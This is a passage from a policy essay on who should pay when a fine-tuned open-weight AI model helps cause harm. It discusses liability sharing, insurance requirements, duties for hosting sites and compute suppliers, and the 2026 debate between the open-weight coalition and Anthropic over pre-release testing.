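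Voluntary insurance doesn't solve the problem. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the person with $30,000 would never have to bear, so many such people won't buy it. A legislature could make insurance compulsory or require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can keep people with few assets out of activities that should be open to them.

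An insurance requirement for everyone who fine-tunes a model would do that. A requirement limited to people who add more than 10^24 operations would affect few hobbyists, because a run of that size costs about $1.7 million at the prices used earlier. But it would not cover the $16,000 run, and criminals would ignore it. If an attacker has no money or nobody can find them, the hospital has to recover its losses from somebody else or bear them itself.

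Even large companies can't pay for the worst harms. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argues in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that liability alone gives companies only weak reasons to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. This seems right, and it is a reason to require testing before release for any model that could help cause a pandemic. Compensation matters more for smaller disasters, such as the attack on the hospital.

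### Sharing the bill

In a 2025 report for Mozilla, Botero Arcila proposed that everyone at fault along the AI supply chain share responsibility. Victims would have better access to evidence, and courts could ease or shift the burden of proof. In some cases, courts and regulators would go further and impose product liability or strict liability.

Access to evidence would help the hospital a lot. The developer has the results of its trials on the smaller model, while the hospital may not know they exist. A court could presume the trials revealed the danger unless the developer produced its records. That would also give developers a reason to keep good records, but without some protection for honest testing, they might test less.

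Dividing fault leaves open who bears the loss when one party can't pay. Suppose the hospital loses $20 million, and a jury assigns 30% of the fault to the developer and 70% to a user with no money. If each party owes only its own share, the hospital receives $6 million. Under joint and several liability, the hospital can collect the full $20 million from the developer, and the developer can then try to recover $14 million from the user. This protects the hospital, but a party with a small share of the fault may pay nearly all the damages. That seems fair if the developer published the exact training run, but harsh if it published only weights. Legislators could limit joint liability to parties that designed the training or knew about a serious danger.

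There is also an economic argument for sharing duties before anything goes wrong. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general developer that builds an AI product, a specialist that adapts it, and a regulator that can set a minimum level of safety for either or both. The two companies divide the revenue by agreement. In the model, a weak requirement for the specialist alone can make the finished product less safe.

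A simple example with invented numbers shows how. Each unit of safety in the finished product brings in $2, which the companies split equally. Each company's cost in dollars is the square of the number of units it adds.

- Without regulation, each company adds 0.5 units, since beyond that point more safety costs it more than it earns. The product reaches a safety level of 1, and the general developer's profit is $0.75.
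- The regulator then requires the specialist to deliver a level of at least 0.9. The general developer can now add nothing, because the specialist must reach 0.9 anyway. The general developer's profit rises to $0.90, the specialist keeps a profit of $0.09, and safety falls from 1 to 0.9.

Laufer and colleagues find that well-chosen requirements for both companies can prevent this and sometimes leave both better off. The result applies only loosely to open weights, because the developer in the example has no agreement with the user and gets no share of the user's revenue. Such a developer may still care about safety to protect its reputation. It might do less safety work if the law made users alone responsible, but Laufer and colleagues' model doesn't cover that case.

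Ball would let AI companies and their business customers divide most risks by contract, perhaps with AI systems negotiating the terms. The contracts could include compensation for outsiders. A reader replied that the central question in the liability debate is what a careless developer owes an injured third party with whom it has no contract. The hospital is such a third party, and it would have no say in the contract's terms.

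### Hosting sites and suppliers of computing power

Gomes lists hosting platforms and suppliers of computing power among the possible targets for liability. Platforms could be liable for hosting large deployments without attestation, a record from the chip that lets others verify what it ran. Suppliers could be liable if they don't vet their customers carefully enough and chips or computing power reach sanctioned buyers.

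Neither company designed the training in the example, so making them pay for every attack would be excessive. They could instead be liable for ignoring a few specific duties. One useful duty would be for hosting sites to require each model's page to state its total compute, including that of the models it came from. Suppliers of computing power can't see a model's history themselves, but with this rule they and regulators could add the figures.

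Hosting sites could not review every model. Hugging Face, the best-known site for open models, had more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes. But very few developers would declare a total above 7.5 × 10^24 operations, and the site could ask them for test results before publication. A capability threshold provides no similar number to declare, so the site would have to rely on the developer's tests.

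Suppliers could also keep identity records and report large runs, as chemical sellers do with large orders, but some users would evade these checks by using smuggled chips. Gomes cites a network that American authorities broke up in 2025 after it had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

### Releases that nobody can undo, and developers abroad

A mistaken release of weights is permanent, but a developer that waits two months for a test unnecessarily can still publish afterwards. This is the best argument for duties that apply before release. Such duties need not always delay the weights, because a developer could publish them first, if they are safe enough by themselves, and add the script after testing the finished model.

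National rules can't reach every developer. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that even sceptics consider roughly equal to the best public models from early that year. Stout explains that adding a company to the main US export blacklist doesn't stop an American from downloading its published model. Trying to ban the file under emergency economic powers would also be difficult because those powers have an exemption for informational materials. The EU's duties apply to foreign developers that place a model on its market, but a fine may be hard to collect from a company with no staff or assets in Europe.

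If people can easily get an equally capable foreign model, strict rules for domestic developers will add little safety. Gomes adds that restrictions without supervised alternatives tend to push users towards foreign providers and informal channels that are harder to observe. This weakens the case for restricting ordinary open models, but less so for a model well ahead of anything already public, because its release would give attackers new capabilities. Duties on suppliers of computing power have an advantage here, since a supplier in Virginia can check a customer who wants to finish Kimi K3 as easily as one who wants to finish an American model.

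### The case for open release

Kimi K3 also started a public argument between American companies. On 24 July 2026, a coalition that Fortune (2026) describes as led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter supporting open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios's *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August, the letter had more than 270 signatories.

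The best argument in Microsoft's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is about defence. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability, and many more researchers can find and fix faults in a model that anyone can inspect. If only a few companies control the best models, one breach or failure can affect many people. Open models also let hospitals, universities and small companies adapt a good model without training one from scratch or depending on a single supplier. The signatories accept that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms".

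The evidence gives them some support. Williams and colleagues found in 2025 that verifiable cases of harm from modified models were surprisingly scarce, though they thought this might be partly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. But waiting for proof of harm is a poor policy for the most dangerous capabilities, because by then anyone may have a copy of the model.

The signatories also ask the government to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. A broad rule could treat many of these as completion tools. If it made every publisher of training software responsible for what users build with it, it would damage the research the signatories want to encourage. Their arguments are weaker against a duty to test a specific script that takes the developer's own model over a threshold, and most open releases include no such script.

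### The case for testing and for upstream liability

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement from the company, which Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He rejects a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He supports mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models made by start-ups and universities.

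Amodei's strongest argument is that nobody should assume in advance that openness helps defenders more than attackers. He fears the opposite in biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence could take years to develop and distribute. Testing each model would provide evidence about such dangers and avoid a general rule for or against open weights. He concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons because it would also benefit.

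The proposal's effect on the invented example depends on what "sufficiently capable" describes, which the statement doesn't specify. If it means the model on the day of release, the developer could publish an unfinished model and avoid the test. If it includes what users can make with the developer's tools, the developer would have to test the finished version.

Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft rents out computing power. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies with closed models stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. Critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, call that regulatory capture. These interests are a reason to check the arguments carefully, but they don't show that either side is wrong. Neither the letter nor Anthropic's statement covers who should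 compensate a victim.

The Future of Life Institute (2023), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, argued for upstream liability. It said that companies providing AI systems should bear more liability than those operating them when the providers control the design and safety features and know more about the testing and data. Sharkey likewise thinks that a developer may have to warn people or add safeguards once it has reason to know how users are modifying its model. Shavell's work provides another reason to hold developers liable, since they can often pay damages when users can't.

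These arguments are strong when the developer wrote the script. When the developer published only weights and a stranger devised the training, the main argument left for holding the developer responsible is that it can pay, and that argument would apply equally to the company that made the chips.
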